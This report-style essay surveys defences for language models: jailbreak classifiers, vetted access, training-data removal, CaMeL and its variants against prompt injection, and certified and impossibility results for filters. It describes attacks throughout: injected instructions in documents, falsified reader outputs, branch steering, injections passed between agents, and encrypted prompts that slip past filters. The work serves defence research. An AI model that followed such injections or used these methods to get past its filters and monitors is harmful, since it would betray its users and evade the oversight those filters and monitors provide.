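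A repair lasts longer if it also blocks related attacks. *Rapid Response* (Peng, Michael and colleagues, 2024) was an early test of whether a repair can do this. The researchers took one example of each of several jailbreak strategies, had a language model write many similar ones, and trained an input classifier on the results. Attack success fell more than 240-fold on jailbreaks of the same kinds and more than 15-fold on unfamiliar variants. These results don't show how well the classifier would block an entirely new strategy.

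Hall (2026), in *One Jailbreak Made Headlines. We Already Had 11*, reports tests by Hall's organisation, 0DIN, which pays researchers for jailbreaks and runs its whole collection against each new model. 130 of the jailbreaks worked on Claude Opus 4.7, 91 on Opus 4.8 and at least 11 on Fable 5, which Anthropic withdrew before the tests were finished. Some of the drop may come from Fable 5's wide safety margin rather than from repairs. Results from old jailbreaks also don't show how well a model would resist a new search.

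UK AISI expected to find more jailbreaks like the ones OpenAI had fixed in GPT-5.6. In one automated red-team study, Fable 5.1 lost most of the improvement that Fable 5 had shown. However, Anthropic reported in September that it had no evidence of a critical-severity jailbreak for Fable 5.1.

Anthropic's 99% figure covers only the technique in Amazon's report, so it doesn't show whether the June repair generalised. A more general repair would also disrupt an unusual amount of legitimate use. When a jailbreak relies on a strange encoding, a classifier can block everything similar and inconvenience few people. But the Amazon researchers had asked the model to fix some code, a routine request, so a classifier that blocked everything similar would make the model nearly useless to programmers.

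### Vetted access

A company can avoid some of these problems by restricting a dangerous capability to approved users. The filter then doesn't have to distinguish good requests from bad ones with the same wording, and an attacker without an account can't search for jailbreaks. Anthropic did this with Mythos 5, but its vetting protects the public only as long as Fable 5's classifiers keep attackers out, because anyone who gets past them reaches the same underlying model.

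Vetting can also let in the wrong people, as the government feared had happened with the telecoms company, and attackers can steal an approved user's account. Anthropic would still need to monitor approved accounts. Strict vetting can also exclude legitimate users. Moussouris expects that most organisations will never qualify for Mythos, including many of those that most need help with security.

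The September system card describes ways to widen access. Life scientists can apply for looser biology safeguards on Mythos 5.1 through a verification programme, and Anthropic planned a similar programme for cybersecurity. All customers on its Enterprise plan can use Claude Security, which runs on Mythos 5.1, scans code for vulnerabilities and suggests patches for a person to review. The tool helps customers with a defensive task without giving them direct access to the model, so a malicious customer has less freedom to use the model for other purposes.

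### Removing dangerous material from training

A developer can also try to prevent a model from learning a dangerous skill. The Next Web's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026) reports that the Chinese company Moonshot removed material on cyberattacks from the training of its October model. This lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%. Its predecessor had scored 33%, so the removal cancelled only about a sixth of the improvement. One likely reason is that much of hacking is skilled programming, which Moonshot did not want to remove.

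Removal may work better for subjects that depend on specialist facts. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) filtered text related to biological threats out of the training data. The resulting models resisted attempts to teach them the missing knowledge with up to 300 million tokens of such text, and the researchers saw no loss of unrelated abilities. But the models could still use dangerous information supplied in the prompt, and an agent with a search tool might find that information itself.

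Unlike a classifier or vetted access, removing a skill from an open-weight model such as Kimi K3.1 Pro can still offer protection after people download it, because there is no separate safeguard to switch off. Removal also takes the skill away from defenders. Anthropic can offer Fable and Mythos from one set of weights, but a company that relied on removal would need to train a second model to give vetted defenders the full skill.

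## CaMeL: limiting what a hijacked agent can do

Most of the defences described so far try to stop an attack from fooling a model. Against prompt injection, a developer can also assume that some attacks will succeed, and build the agent so that a fooled model can't do serious harm. CaMeL, short for "capabilities for machine learning", is the best-known design of this kind. Edoardo Debenedetti, Ilia Shumailov and colleagues described it in the Google DeepMind paper *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025). CaMeL surrounds its language models with ordinary program code that decides which actions go ahead. That code doesn't interpret English, so it can't follow injected instructions.

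### Two models and an interpreter

CaMeL builds on a design that Willison proposed in 2023, which splits the agent's work between two models. The first, the planner, reads the user's request and the descriptions of the available tools, but never the contents of an email, file or web page. It writes a short program in a restricted form of Python to carry out the request. The second model, the reader, handles the untrusted text. The program gives the reader a document and a question, and the reader returns an answer in a fixed format, such as an email address. The reader can't call tools, and the planner never receives its answers.

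A piece of ordinary software, the interpreter, runs the program and makes the tool calls. It also attaches a label to every value. Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLoT*, explain that the label records where the value came from and who may read it. A value made from two others inherits the sources of both, and only people who may read both can read the result. Suppose the user, Bob and Carol may read a report, and the user, Bob and Dan may read some meeting notes. The permitted readers of a summary of the two are

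{user, Bob, Carol} ∩ {user, Bob, Dan} = {user, Bob}.

Before each tool call, the interpreter runs a policy, a small function that checks the call and the labels on its inputs and then allows or refuses it. A policy for sending document d to a set of recipients R might allow the call only if

R ⊆ readers(d),

which means that every recipient already has permission to read the document.

### Sending Bob a document

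Willison (2025), in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, reproduces the paper's main example. The user asks the agent to send Bob the document he requested at their last meeting, and adds that the notes of the meeting contain Bob's address and say which document he wanted. The planner might write this program:

```
notes    = find_file("latest meeting notes")
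name     = ask_reader("Which document did Bob want?", notes)
address  = ask_reader("What is Bob's email address?", notes)
document = fetch_file(name)
send_email(to=address, attachment=document)
```

Suppose somebody has hidden an instruction in the notes telling the agent to forward the user's whole inbox to an outsider. Even if the reader follows the instruction, the attack fails because the reader has no tools and the program has no step that forwards the inbox.

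A subtler instruction tells the reader to return the outsider's address as Bob's. Separating the two models doesn't stop this, because the program will send the document to whatever address the reader returns. Debenedetti and colleagues pointed out this flaw in Willison's design and added the labels and policies to fix it. At the program's last line, the interpreter finds that the outsider isn't permitted to read the document, so it refuses to send the email or asks the user to approve it.

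Some errors can still get through. The hidden instruction could change the document's name instead of the address. If Bob has permission to read both documents, the policy allows the email and he receives the wrong document. The planner may also misinterpret the request without any attack.

A stricter policy can leave safety dependent on the user's judgement. In a similar example, Willison describes a rule that makes the agent ask the user before emailing anyone who isn't trusted. Bob's real address comes from notes that other people can edit, so the user would have to approve even the genuine email unless Bob was already on a trusted list. The user might also approve a false address that looked like Bob's.

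### What the guarantee covers

*Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) defines the guarantee in two parts. The first is control-flow integrity, which means that the agent's tool calls follow a plan that depends only on the user's request and other trusted information. Outside text can affect which branch of the plan runs, but it can't add a step. The second is that every tool call complies with the policy.

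Neither part depends on how clever the injection is. A search program that tries a million injections can at most gain full control of the reader's answers, and the design already allows for that. But the guarantee holds only if the user's request and the tool descriptions are trustworthy, the labels and policies are right, and the interpreter tracks every value correctly.

CaMeL's interpreter doesn't fully meet the last condition. Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026), in *The LLMbda Calculus*, found several ways for CaMeL's labels to be wrong. In one, a program changes a value only if some secret condition holds. CaMeL marks the value as secret when the change happens, but not when the program skips it. The unchanged value reveals as much about the secret, yet its label still lets anyone read it. In another, putting an untrusted value inside a longer piece of text makes CaMeL treat it as trusted.

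The third leak comes from CaMeL retrying programs that fail. The restart code is outside the part of CaMeL that tracks labels, and whether a run fails can depend on a secret. Over many restarts, the pattern of failures could reveal the secret bit by bit.

Engineers can fix faults like these. Garby and colleagues built their own agent on an interpreter whose labelling rules they had proved correct with the proof checker Lean. Debenedetti and colleagues published no comparable proof for CaMeL, but called formal verification a "crucial direction" for later work.

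### How many tasks CaMeL can still do

*Indirect Prompt Injections* (Bhagwatkar, Kasa and colleagues, 2025) compares CaMeL's published AgentDojo results for GPT-4o with a new run of the same model without a defence. Attacks succeeded 57.7% of the time against the undefended agent and never against CaMeL. Without an attack, the undefended agent completed 83.0% of the user's tasks and CaMeL completed 53.6%. Under attack, CaMeL completed slightly more than the undefended agent, 54.5% against 50.0%, probably because a hijacked agent often fails to finish the user's task. CaMeL also used 2.82 times as many input tokens and 2.73 times as many output tokens.

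In *SecureClaw* (2026), CaMeL stopped all 629 attacks but completed only 29 of 97 harmless tasks. This result doesn't support the claim in *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) that CaMeL has "comparable task performance". However, the test used an adapted version of the released code, and the adaptation may have caused some of the failures.

CaMeL can fail to complete a task because the planner has to write its program before seeing any data, or because the policies block some of the program's steps. Later tests measured these two effects separately.

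| What the test added | Models and tasks | Tasks completed before and after | Drop in points | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CaMeL as published | GPT-4o, all of AgentDojo | 83.0% to 53.6% | 29 | Bhagwatkar and colleagues |
| Policies only | GPT-5.2, AgentDojo banking | 66.7% to 37.5% | 29 | Garby and colleagues |
| Policies only | MiMo-v2.5, AgentDojo banking | 70.8% to 37.5% | 33 | Garby and colleagues |
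| Advance planning only | average of five models, industrial maintenance | not applicable | 22 | Peters-Gill and colleagues |
| Advance planning only | Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5, industrial maintenance | not applicable | 13 | Peters-Gill and colleagues |

The banking rows come from only 16 tasks, each run three times, so the exact rates are very uncertain. The last two rows suggest that stronger models lose less from planning in advance, probably because they are better at predicting what a program will need, but better planning can't help with a task that the policy forbids.

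The policies stopped very few additional attacks in the banking tests. In 97 of the 144 combinations of user task and attack, the attacker needed a tool call that no sensible plan for the user's task would include, so planning in advance was enough to stop the attack. Of the attack runs that completed, 5 of 622 succeeded with the policies off and none of 588 succeeded with them on. The policies also reduced the number of completed tasks on this benchmark by nearly half.

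That comparison probably understates the value of the policies. AgentDojo's attacks mostly try to give the agent a new task, which never reaches CaMeL's planner. An attacker who knew the design would try to change the reader's answers instead, as with the false address in Bob's case, and only the policies protect against that.

Weak attacks also make it hard to compare CaMeL with simpler defences. Bhagwatkar and colleagues tested their own filter, a language model that rewrites everything the tools return and removes suspicious instructions. It also reduced attack success to zero, and the agent completed 74.1% of harmless tasks, many more than with CaMeL. However, the test used one fixed style of attack, and Bhagwatkar and colleagues themselves conclude that the benchmark's attacks are too weak. An attacker may find wording that the filter doesn't recognise, as attackers did with the detectors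 in the retest by Nasr and colleagues, whereas no wording can add a step to CaMeL's program.

Fixed attacks also rarely work on the strongest models, even without a defence. Peters-Gill and colleagues ran 949 of them against each model, and none succeeded against GPT-5.5 while 1.5% succeeded against Claude Fable 5. Such tests can therefore show little about how much protection CaMeL adds for these models.

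Separating the models can help protect the user's privacy. The reader's task is easier than the planner's, so a small model on the user's own computer may be able to do it. The company that runs the planner would then see the request but not the user's files.

### Tasks that depend on what the agent finds

Suppose a user asks an agent to do everything on today's to-do list. The planner can't write the steps in advance because they depend on what is on the list, which the agent hasn't read yet. Peters-Gill and colleagues found that most of the tasks CaMeL failed had this problem to some degree. It became clear that another step was needed only after a tool had returned its result, when it was too late to change the program. In other cases, a tool couldn't find data for the right machine or dates and returned data for similar ones, and the program continued anyway.

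Microsoft researchers gave the planner more freedom in FIDES, an agent that plans one step at a time (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, 2025). Information-flow control, a method decades older than language models, labels data by trustworthiness and confidentiality and passes the labels on to everything derived from that data. FIDES shows the planner trusted tool results and hides untrusted ones behind variable names. The planner can pass a hidden result to another tool without reading it, or have an isolated model extract a short answer from it.

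The planner can also open the result and read it. After that, FIDES treats every decision the planner makes as untrusted, and the policies block important actions such as sending money. A fooled planner can still read and summarise, but it can't do much harm. With suitable policies, FIDES stopped every injection in AgentDojo. Under the same policies, with GPT-4o it completed 8% more tasks than a basic labelled agent, and with OpenAI's o1 it completed 16% more. Hiding the text was not enough by itself, because some attacks succeeded without the policy checks.

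CaMeL is harder to apply to agents that operate a computer by looking at the screen, since they normally choose each click after seeing the result of the last one. In *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026), the planner writes programs with a branch for each situation it can foresee, such as a cookie notice or a browser that is already open. The programs averaged about 41 tool calls and 40 branches, compared with 5 and 4 for AgentDojo. At best, the agent kept 57% of the performance of leading models. Some small open models improved by up to 19%.

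Programs with more branches also give an attacker more actions to choose from. One of the banking tasks asks the agent to read a file and follow its instructions exactly. In two of Garby and colleagues' runs with the policies off, the planner wrote a program with a branch for every tool and used the file's contents to select among them. An injection in the file could then trigger any tool without adding a step to the plan. CaMeL's guarantee about control flow still held, but it gave no protection because the plan already allowed every tool.

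Some researchers openly accept the loss of flexibility. In 2025, Luca Beurer-Kellner, Beat Buesser and colleagues published *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, a catalogue of safer designs. According to the summary Willison quotes, the patterns limit agents in order to "explicitly prevent them from solving arbitrary tasks". This is a reasonable trade-off for a company whose agent does one job, such as booking meeting rooms. It is less attractive for a general assistant, which people buy to handle requests that nobody planned for.

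### Who writes the policies

Someone has to decide who may read each document and what each tool may do with it. In *Operationalizing CaMeL*, Tallam and Miller (2025) argue that a large organisation with hundreds of tools would end up with duplicated and inconsistent rules. They recommend central libraries of shared rules, such as a rule that limits sharing to within the company. They offer little evidence of how well this works for agents, but CaMeL could reuse some of the access rules that companies already maintain for their files and staff.

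A few general policies may also cover most tools. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues, 2026), a later paper from Microsoft, uses two. One allows an important action only if no untrusted text influenced the decision to take it. The other allows the agent to send data only to people permitted to read it. Kolluri and colleagues consider these two policies sufficient for most practical situations, including all of AgentDojo.

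Some rules can't be expressed as a check on one tool call. Nikolaou and colleagues give the example of a security team that wants its agent to resolve or escalate every incident ticket before it finishes. CaMeL checks actions one at a time, so it has no natural way to detect that a required action never happened. Their extension, CaMeLoT, examines the whole program before it runs and looks for any path that breaks a rule. If it finds one, it describes the path to the planner, which tries to repair the program.

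Checking in advance can also save work. Suppose the agent needs approval before it disconnects a computer from the network, but the planner's program doesn't request it. CaMeL would detect this only at the last step, perhaps after a long investigation, while CaMeLoT would detect it before the first. However, CaMeLoT simplifies loops when it checks them, so it sometimes rejects a safe program. It also can't check whether the rules themselves are sensible.

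### Users who approve everything

When a policy stops an action, the system can ask the user to approve it. People who see many such requests start to approve them without reading, which weakens the protection. Debenedetti and colleagues list this problem among CaMeL's limitations.

An agent without labels may have to ask the user for approval even more often. GitHub's Copilot Chat, for example, lets its agent read without asking but requires approval for other tool calls. Kolluri and colleagues counted how many approvals different agents needed on AgentDojo. The table gives their results with OpenAI's o3-mini. Prudentia is their version of FIDES, in which the planner knows the policies and tries to avoid steps that would need approval.

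| Agent | Approvals needed for completed tasks | Tasks completed without any approval |
|---|---|---|
| Asks before every important action | 48 | 24.3% |
| Labels and policies added | 32 | 35.5% |
| FIDES | 19 | 50.1% |
| Prudentia | about 17 | 59.1% |

By this measure, labels make an agent less of a nuisance. Researchers usually overlook this when they report that a defended agent completes fewer tasks, because they count only the tasks it finishes alone and compare it with an undefended agent that would need constant supervision to be safe.

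Prudentia can also ask the user to vouch for a document instead of approving each action based on it. If an email contains ten jobs for the agent, the user answers one question instead of ten, but a careless approval then allows all ten actions. Kolluri and colleagues assume that the user always rejects an injected action, so their tests don't measure how often a tired person would approve one.

In the agent built by Garby and colleagues, the planner could mark outside data as trusted while writing the program, without consulting the user. Attacks succeeded in 2 of 1,296 runs. In both, the user had asked the agent to pay a bill according to a text file, and the attacker had replaced the file's contents with a different payment request. When the planner could not mark data as trusted, the agent blocked this attack but completed fewer legitimate tasks.

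The Rule of Two, which allows an agent only two of three risky properties unless something reliable supervises it, is much simpler to apply than CaMeL. It needs only a list of what the agent can do in a session, with no labels or special interpreter. The request to send Bob a document breaks the rule because the agent reads notes that others can edit, has access to private files and sends email. A company that followed the rule without an automatic check would need a person to supervise the whole task. With CaMeL, code does most of the supervision, and the user decides only when the policy doesn't allow an action.

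Meta presents the rule as a stopgap until models can reliably detect and refuse injections. Its diagram labels any two of the properties "safe", which overstates the protection. If an agent reads strangers' web pages and can edit a public wiki, an injection could make it vandalise the wiki even if it has no access to private data.

### False content and permitted actions

A policy on email recipients doesn't check whether the email is true. If a supplier's web page contains an instruction to describe its product as the cheapest, the model that reads the page may include that claim in a summary, and the agent will send the summary to the right person. Tallam and Miller add that a summary could repeat a hidden instruction, such as a request to forward a file to some address, and the person who reads it might follow it. They suggest checking the agent's output for such instructions, which would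 mean relying on another filter.

False content can also steer the program, which Foerster and colleagues call branch steering. For example, because many websites show a cookie notice, a planner may include a step that finds the notice and closes it. If an attacker buys an advertisement on the site and makes it look like a cookie notice, the agent clicks on it and lands on the attacker's page, even though every action it took was in the plan.

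Policies are little help here, because the same click can close a notice, delete a file or open a malicious site. Foerster and colleagues tried two other checks. One compares what the model reports seeing with the web page's code, and the other asks a second model whether the chosen spot on the screen makes sense. They also designed an attack on each check to expose its limits. Against the second check, they used gradients to alter an advertisement's pixels so that the model reported a convincing reason for clicking where the attacker wanted. Optimised attacks therefore remain useful against this kind of agent, though they can only select among actions the planner has already allowed.

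How much this matters depends on the agent's tools. Bob's colleagues can probably tolerate an occasional wrong attachment. But if an agent approves invoices, an attacker may need only a false number, so a company would want to check the amount and the payee separately.

### Agents that give each other instructions

Many companies now use several specialised agents under a coordinating one, and this can break CaMeL's guarantee even if every agent runs CaMeL. In an experiment by Peters-Gill and colleagues, a user asked for a summary of some job applications to be sent to a colleague, Julie, on Slack. One agent read the applications from a database that contained an injection. The coordinating agent put the summary into a message telling a third agent to send it to Julie. The third agent's planner treated the whole message, including the injected part, as its user's request and added a step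 that emailed the applicants' data to an outsider.

The injection started as untrusted data and became a trusted instruction when it passed from one agent to another. Multi-CaMeL fixes this by giving agents two separate channels. One carries instructions, and the interpreter keeps anything a tool has returned out of it. The other carries data, which the receiving planner can use by name but not read.

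In a version of AgentDojo with several agents, the average attack success rate across five models was 12.9% with no defence, 0.2% with a separate CaMeL for each agent and zero with multi-CaMeL. All the successful attacks against the separate CaMeLs had crossed between agents in this way. On the industrial maintenance tasks, the second channel lowered the completion rate by another 3.2 percentage points on average, and by less than one point for the two strongest models. Multi-CaMeL covers only agents arranged in a hierarchy, so agents that share a memory or message each other freely would need a different method.

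### Requests from the user

None of these designs helps against jailbreaks, because they all treat the user's request as trustworthy. Kolluri and colleagues explicitly exclude jailbreaks and malicious instructions in tool descriptions. If the user asks for help with a weapon, CaMeL's planner receives the request directly, and only the model's training or a separate classifier can stop the planner from complying.

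Even an honest user may pass on an attacker's prompt. Tallam and Miller describe attackers who use phishing messages to get a harmful prompt into an agent. If the user pastes such a prompt into the chat, the planner treats it as the user's request and may write a program that carries it out. The policies still apply to that program, so it can't send a document to someone who isn't allowed to read it, but within those limits it can do whatever the attacker asked.

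## Mathematical guarantees and proofs of what filters cannot do

CaMeL guarantees limits on which actions an agent can take, even if an attacker fools the model that reads outside text. Researchers have also tried to prove that a classifier or filter will itself resist attack, but so far they have succeeded only for narrow kinds of attack. A broader proof would end the cycle of publishing defences and then breaking them. Since 2025, other researchers have proved that certain perfect filters can't exist, although some of these proofs rule out less than their headline claims suggest.

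### Randomised smoothing

A certified defence comes with a proof that no attack within a stated limit can succeed. The limit might be the size of a change to a picture or the number of tokens added to a prompt. The proof covers even attacks nobody has invented yet, so a better search program doesn't help an attacker who stays within the limit.

Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, worked out the exact guarantee for one such defence on images. The defender makes many copies of a picture, adds random noise to each, runs an ordinary classifier on all of them and takes the most common label. Let σ be the standard deviation of the noise and p the probability that a noisy copy gets the winning label. No change to the picture smaller than

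R = σ Φ⁻¹(p)

can alter the result. Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, and the size of a change is the square root of the sum of the squared pixel changes. If σ = 0.5 and p = 0.9, then Φ⁻¹(0.9) is about 1.28 and R is about 0.64.

The proof looks for the worst case. A change of size s moves the whole cloud of noisy copies by a distance s. Among all the classifiers that give the winning label with probability p, the one that loses most from this move has a flat boundary at right angles to it. For that classifier, the probability of the winning label falls to

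Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − s/σ),

which stays above one half as long as s is less than R. In the example, a change of size 0.5 could lower the probability from 90% to 61% at worst, so the label would still win. The proof needs no information about how the classifier works, so it applies to networks of any size.

The certified changes are small. With pixel values from 0 to 1, a change of size 1 could turn one pixel from black to white or alter 1,000 pixels by 8/255 each. On ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs in 1,000 categories, Cohen and colleagues certified correct answers for 49% of pictures against changes up to 0.5, but only 12% against changes up to 3. Adding more noise allows larger changes to be certified but also obscures what is in the picture.

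Certification also takes many model runs, because the defender can only estimate p by sampling. If all n noisy copies get the same label, the defender can be 99.9% sure that p is at least 0.001^(1/n). With σ = 0.5, that gives a radius of 0.75 for 100 copies and 1.9 for 100,000. *Randomized Smoothing Meets Vision-Language Models* (2025) reports that certification usually requires tens to hundreds of thousands of samples per input, which is impractical when each sample is a run of a large model.

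### Erase-and-check

*Certifying LLM Safety against Adversarial Prompting* (Kumar, Agarwal and colleagues, 2023) introduced erase-and-check, a method for prompts that deletes tokens instead of adding noise. A safety filter checks the whole prompt, then the prompt without its last token, then without its last two, and so on up to d tokens. The system blocks the prompt if the filter flags any version. If an attacker adds a suffix of at most d tokens to a harmful request that the filter recognises, one of the shortened versions is the original request, so the filter is certain to flag it, however long the attacker searched for the suffix.

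This takes d + 1 checks. If the attacker can add tokens elsewhere, the defender has to try many more deletions. The table shows the number of checks for a prompt of 100 tokens.

| Where the attacker may add tokens | Up to 3 tokens | Up to 20 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| At the end | 4 | 21 |
| In one block anywhere | 298 | 1,811 |
| Scattered anywhere | 166,751 | about 7 × 10²⁰ |

Even with a small, fast filter, Kumar and colleagues needed 28 seconds per prompt to cover six scattered tokens.

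Each check is another chance to reject a harmless prompt. If a filter wrongly flagged 0.1% of texts, independently each time, 21 checks would reject about 2% of harmless prompts and 1,811 checks about 84%. Real checks run on nearly identical texts, so their errors overlap and the totals would be lower. The small filter, which had also been trained on shortened harmless prompts, rejected under 2% of harmless prompts even when the defence covered blocks of up to 30 tokens. But Anthropic's classifiers refuse only 0.05% of real traffic, so a rate near 2% would be high for a commercial chatbot.

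Kumar and colleagues also tried a faster version that checks a random 30% of the shortened prompts. It caught more than 90% of optimised suffixes but offers no guarantee. They optimised those suffixes against the underlying filter rather than the faster defence, so an adaptive attacker might do better.

### Attacks outside the certificate

A certificate of this kind covers only the harmful requests that the underlying filter recognises. When Kumar and colleagues used the language model Llama 2 as the filter, it recognised 92% of a set of harmful requests. An attacker may not need a suffix for the other 8%. The small filter recognised all 120 requests in its test, but by the 3/n rule its true miss rate could be as high as 2.5%.

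Rewording is a bigger problem. Suppose the homework tutor's filter detects "give me the answers", and a pupil asks instead for a scene in which a teacher reads the answers aloud. Deleting words from the second request never produces the first, so the certificate doesn't apply. Counting changed tokens doesn't help much either, because adding "not" can reverse a sentence's meaning, and a paraphrase can preserve the meaning while replacing every word. *Beyond Red-Teaming* (Kezins, Ekka and colleagues, 2026) describes finding a usable, meaningful measure of closeness between texts as an open problem. Many of the successful injections in the retest by Nasr and colleagues were ordinary office sentences, which a limit on added tokens would not have covered.

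Newer certificates still count tokens. Cheng, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Provable Defense Framework for LLM Jailbreaks via Noise-Augumented Alignment*, have the model judge many versions of a prompt, each with a random selection of its tokens removed. In the simplest form of this idea, the system keeps k of n tokens each time. If the attacker has changed m tokens, the chance that a version contains none of them is

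C(n − m, k) / C(n, k),

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. With 100 tokens and 20 kept, three changed tokens leave 51% of versions untouched. The attacker can then swing at most 49% of the votes, so a verdict that began with more than 99% of them is safe. Four changed tokens could affect 60% of versions, and no majority would be safe. Keeping only ten tokens raises the limit to six changes, but the model must then judge a request from a tenth of its words.

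Cheng and colleagues train the model to cope with such gaps and leave the fixed parts of the prompt intact. They report that gradient attacks on Llama 3 succeeded 1.2% of the time, down from 84.2%, and that the model kept 94.1% of its usefulness on harmless requests. Gradient attacks usually change a limited number of tokens, so this defence works better against them than it would against a complete rewording.

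Two other 2026 papers extend the same approach. *Guaranteed Jailbreaking Defense via Disrupt-and-Rectify Smoothing* applies smoothing to closed models, and *Certified Multi-Turn Robustness for LLM Safety via Compositional Bounds and Safety Persistence* deals with whole conversations. A guarantee covers only the changes to the input that its proof allows, so a buyer needs to know which changes those are to judge its value.

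Kezins and colleagues avoided measuring distance between texts by working with a classifier's internal representations. They drew a box around the representations of 10,000 toxic texts and asked whether the classifier's last step would flag every point inside. That step multiplies each number in the representation by a weight wᵢ and adds a constant b. If the i-th number ranges from lᵢ to uᵢ within the box, the lowest possible score is

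Σ min(wᵢlᵢ, wᵢuᵢ) + b,

so one short calculation covers the whole box. All three classifiers they tested failed, whichever boxes they used. This is weaker evidence of a hole than it may seem, because a point in the box need not correspond to any real text. For the largest classifier, a single box also contained only 23% of the toxic texts that the researchers had kept back for testing.

### A filter weaker than the model it guards

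In *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025) proved that if time-lock puzzles exist, there are some models for which a developer cannot build an efficient filter. A time-lock puzzle is a locked message that is quick to make but takes a set amount of computation to open, and using more computers at once doesn't speed up the opening. Cryptographers have good reasons to think such puzzles exist but have not proved it.

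The theorem also assumes that the filter does much less computation than the model. This is realistic, because a filter that checks every request has to be cheap. A puzzle can then be easy enough for the model to open but too slow for the filter. Ball and colleagues describe a model that opens such puzzles and obeys the requests inside, and an attacker whose prompts look like ordinary ones. Let r be the share of the attacker's prompts that a filter blocks, and f the share of harmless prompts of the kind they imitate. For every sufficiently fast filter,

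r ≈ f.

A filter that blocked 0.05% of those harmless prompts would stop only about 0.05% of the attacks. To stop half the attacks, it would have to block half the harmless prompts.

If the model shares a secret key with the attacker, a filter fails even if it does far more computation than the model. The proof needs only a weaker, more widely accepted cryptographic assumption. This result matters to anyone who puts a filter around a model they don't trust, since whoever trained the model could have planted the key.

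Ball and colleagues prove a similar result for filters that read the model's output, but it depends on an unusual definition of harm, in which neither the model nor the filter has access to the standard that decides which outputs are harmful. They accept that output filters are easy to build when harm is easy to recognise, so the theorem is more relevant to something like a business plan with a concealed flaw than to readable instructions for a weapon.

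The main theorem shows only that some models cannot be filtered, so Quanta Magazine's headline, *Cryptographers Show That AI Protections Will Always Have Holes* (2025), claims too much. Ball and colleagues admit that the model in their proof is contrived, since ordinary chatbots aren't built to look for hidden puzzles. But they argue that contrived weaknesses have become real before. They cite a 2016 theft of more than $60 million from a system built on the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, though one example doesn't show how often this happens.

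Experiments provide better evidence that the gap between filter and model matters. Quanta Magazine describes a later study in which Jaiden Fairoze and colleagues disguised forbidden requests so that Gemini, DeepSeek and Grok could read them but the filters couldn't. SC Media's *New attack bypasses AI guardrails by encrypting malicious prompts* (2026) reported in August on attacks that encrypted instructions to hide them from filters. These attacks show that some deployed filters were too weak, but not that a stronger one would have failed.

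### Other impossibility theorems

*No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard* (Amer, Kinczel and Long, 2026) shows that if a model can produce any text and computing time is unlimited, a perfect filter exists exactly when the policy is decidable. A policy is decidable if some program can always determine, in a finite time, whether an output breaks it. A ban on a list of phrases is decidable, but a ban on programs that would ever delete a file is not, because no program can predict what every other program will do. For an undecidable policy, every filter makes infinitely many mistakes, and a filter that lets nothing forbidden through must block infinitely many harmless outputs.

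Amer and colleagues stress that their theorem sets no minimum for the average error rate, since a filter can make infinitely many mistakes and still be wrong only rarely. In principle, it could be right about every text shorter than a million pages and make mistakes only on longer ones. They also prove that a monitor that sees each action of a running program, and can stop it, can exactly enforce some rules that no filter could exactly enforce by reading the program beforehand. This is an argument for controlling actions, as CaMeL does, rather than judging text.

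*Robust AI Security and Alignment* (Vassilev, 2025) draws a broader conclusion from Gödel's incompleteness theorem, which shows that any fixed set of mathematical rules leaves some truths unprovable. NIST, where Vassilev works, announced in June 2026 that no finite set of guardrails can withstand every adversarial prompt.

The published proof shows that, for any checker, there are forbidden prompts for which the checker can't verify a certain true statement, namely that every program that outputs the prompt is longer than some number n. A filter can block a prompt without verifying this, so the proof doesn't establish that every filter must miss some forbidden prompts. The result of Amer and colleagues also provides a counterexample, since a program can enforce a list of banned phrases perfectly, although such a list would be a poor safety policy.

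*The Defense Trilemma* (Bhatt, Munshi et al., 2026) proves that no defence that rewrites prompts before the model reads them can do all three of the following: leave safe prompts unchanged, treat similar prompts similarly, and make every prompt safe. Suppose each prompt has a danger score from 0 to 1, and scores below 0.5 are safe. The defence must leave prompts scoring 0.49, 0.499 and 0.4999 unchanged. If its output can't jump suddenly between similar prompts, it must also leave a prompt scoring 0.5 unchanged, even though that prompt isn't safe.

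Bhatt and colleagues checked the proof in Lean, so the doubt is about whether it applies to real systems. Text changes in steps, and a filter that blocks a prompt outright makes the kind of jump that the theorem excludes. They acknowledge that their main results don't cover hard blocking, output filters or changes to the model's training. Their separate theorem for finite sets of prompts shows only that a complete defence must sometimes turn two different prompts into the same one, which matters little if one of them was an attack.

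### What a defender can still do

A company can avoid the conditions of Ball and colleagues' main theorem by giving the filter more computation. Ball and colleagues object that a filter as powerful as the model would raise the question of how to make the filter safe, and that the company might as well use it in place of the model. But a filter has a much narrower job than a chatbot, so a developer may be able to train and test it more thoroughly.

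The compute required is a more practical objection. A cascade would reduce it, but a lightweight first stage that checks only the text would miss a well-hidden request. Filters that sample the model's answers can also miss harmful behaviour. *On the Limits of Support-Preserving Alignment and Bounded Filtering* (2026) considers filters that can query the model only a fixed number of times per input. If a model gives a harmful answer once in 10,000 tries, a filter that samples 100 answers will get no harmful answer 99% of the time.

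A detector that reads the model's internal state, such as the linear probe in Anthropic's classifiers, avoids part of this problem. The model has to recover a hidden request before it can obey, and this may leave traces that a probe can detect. Ball and colleagues conclude only that filters outside the model aren't enough. *Why Safety Probes Catch Liars But Miss Fanatics* (2026) tries to extend the cryptographic argument to probes, but its proof treats the model as a black box, and the extension to probes that read its internal state remains a conjecture.

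Running a classifier on the output also helps, because an attacker who hides a request usually still wants a usable answer, and the classifier can recognise that answer if it is in plain language. The attacker can ask for a disguised answer, but such tricks made Claude less capable in Anthropic's tests.

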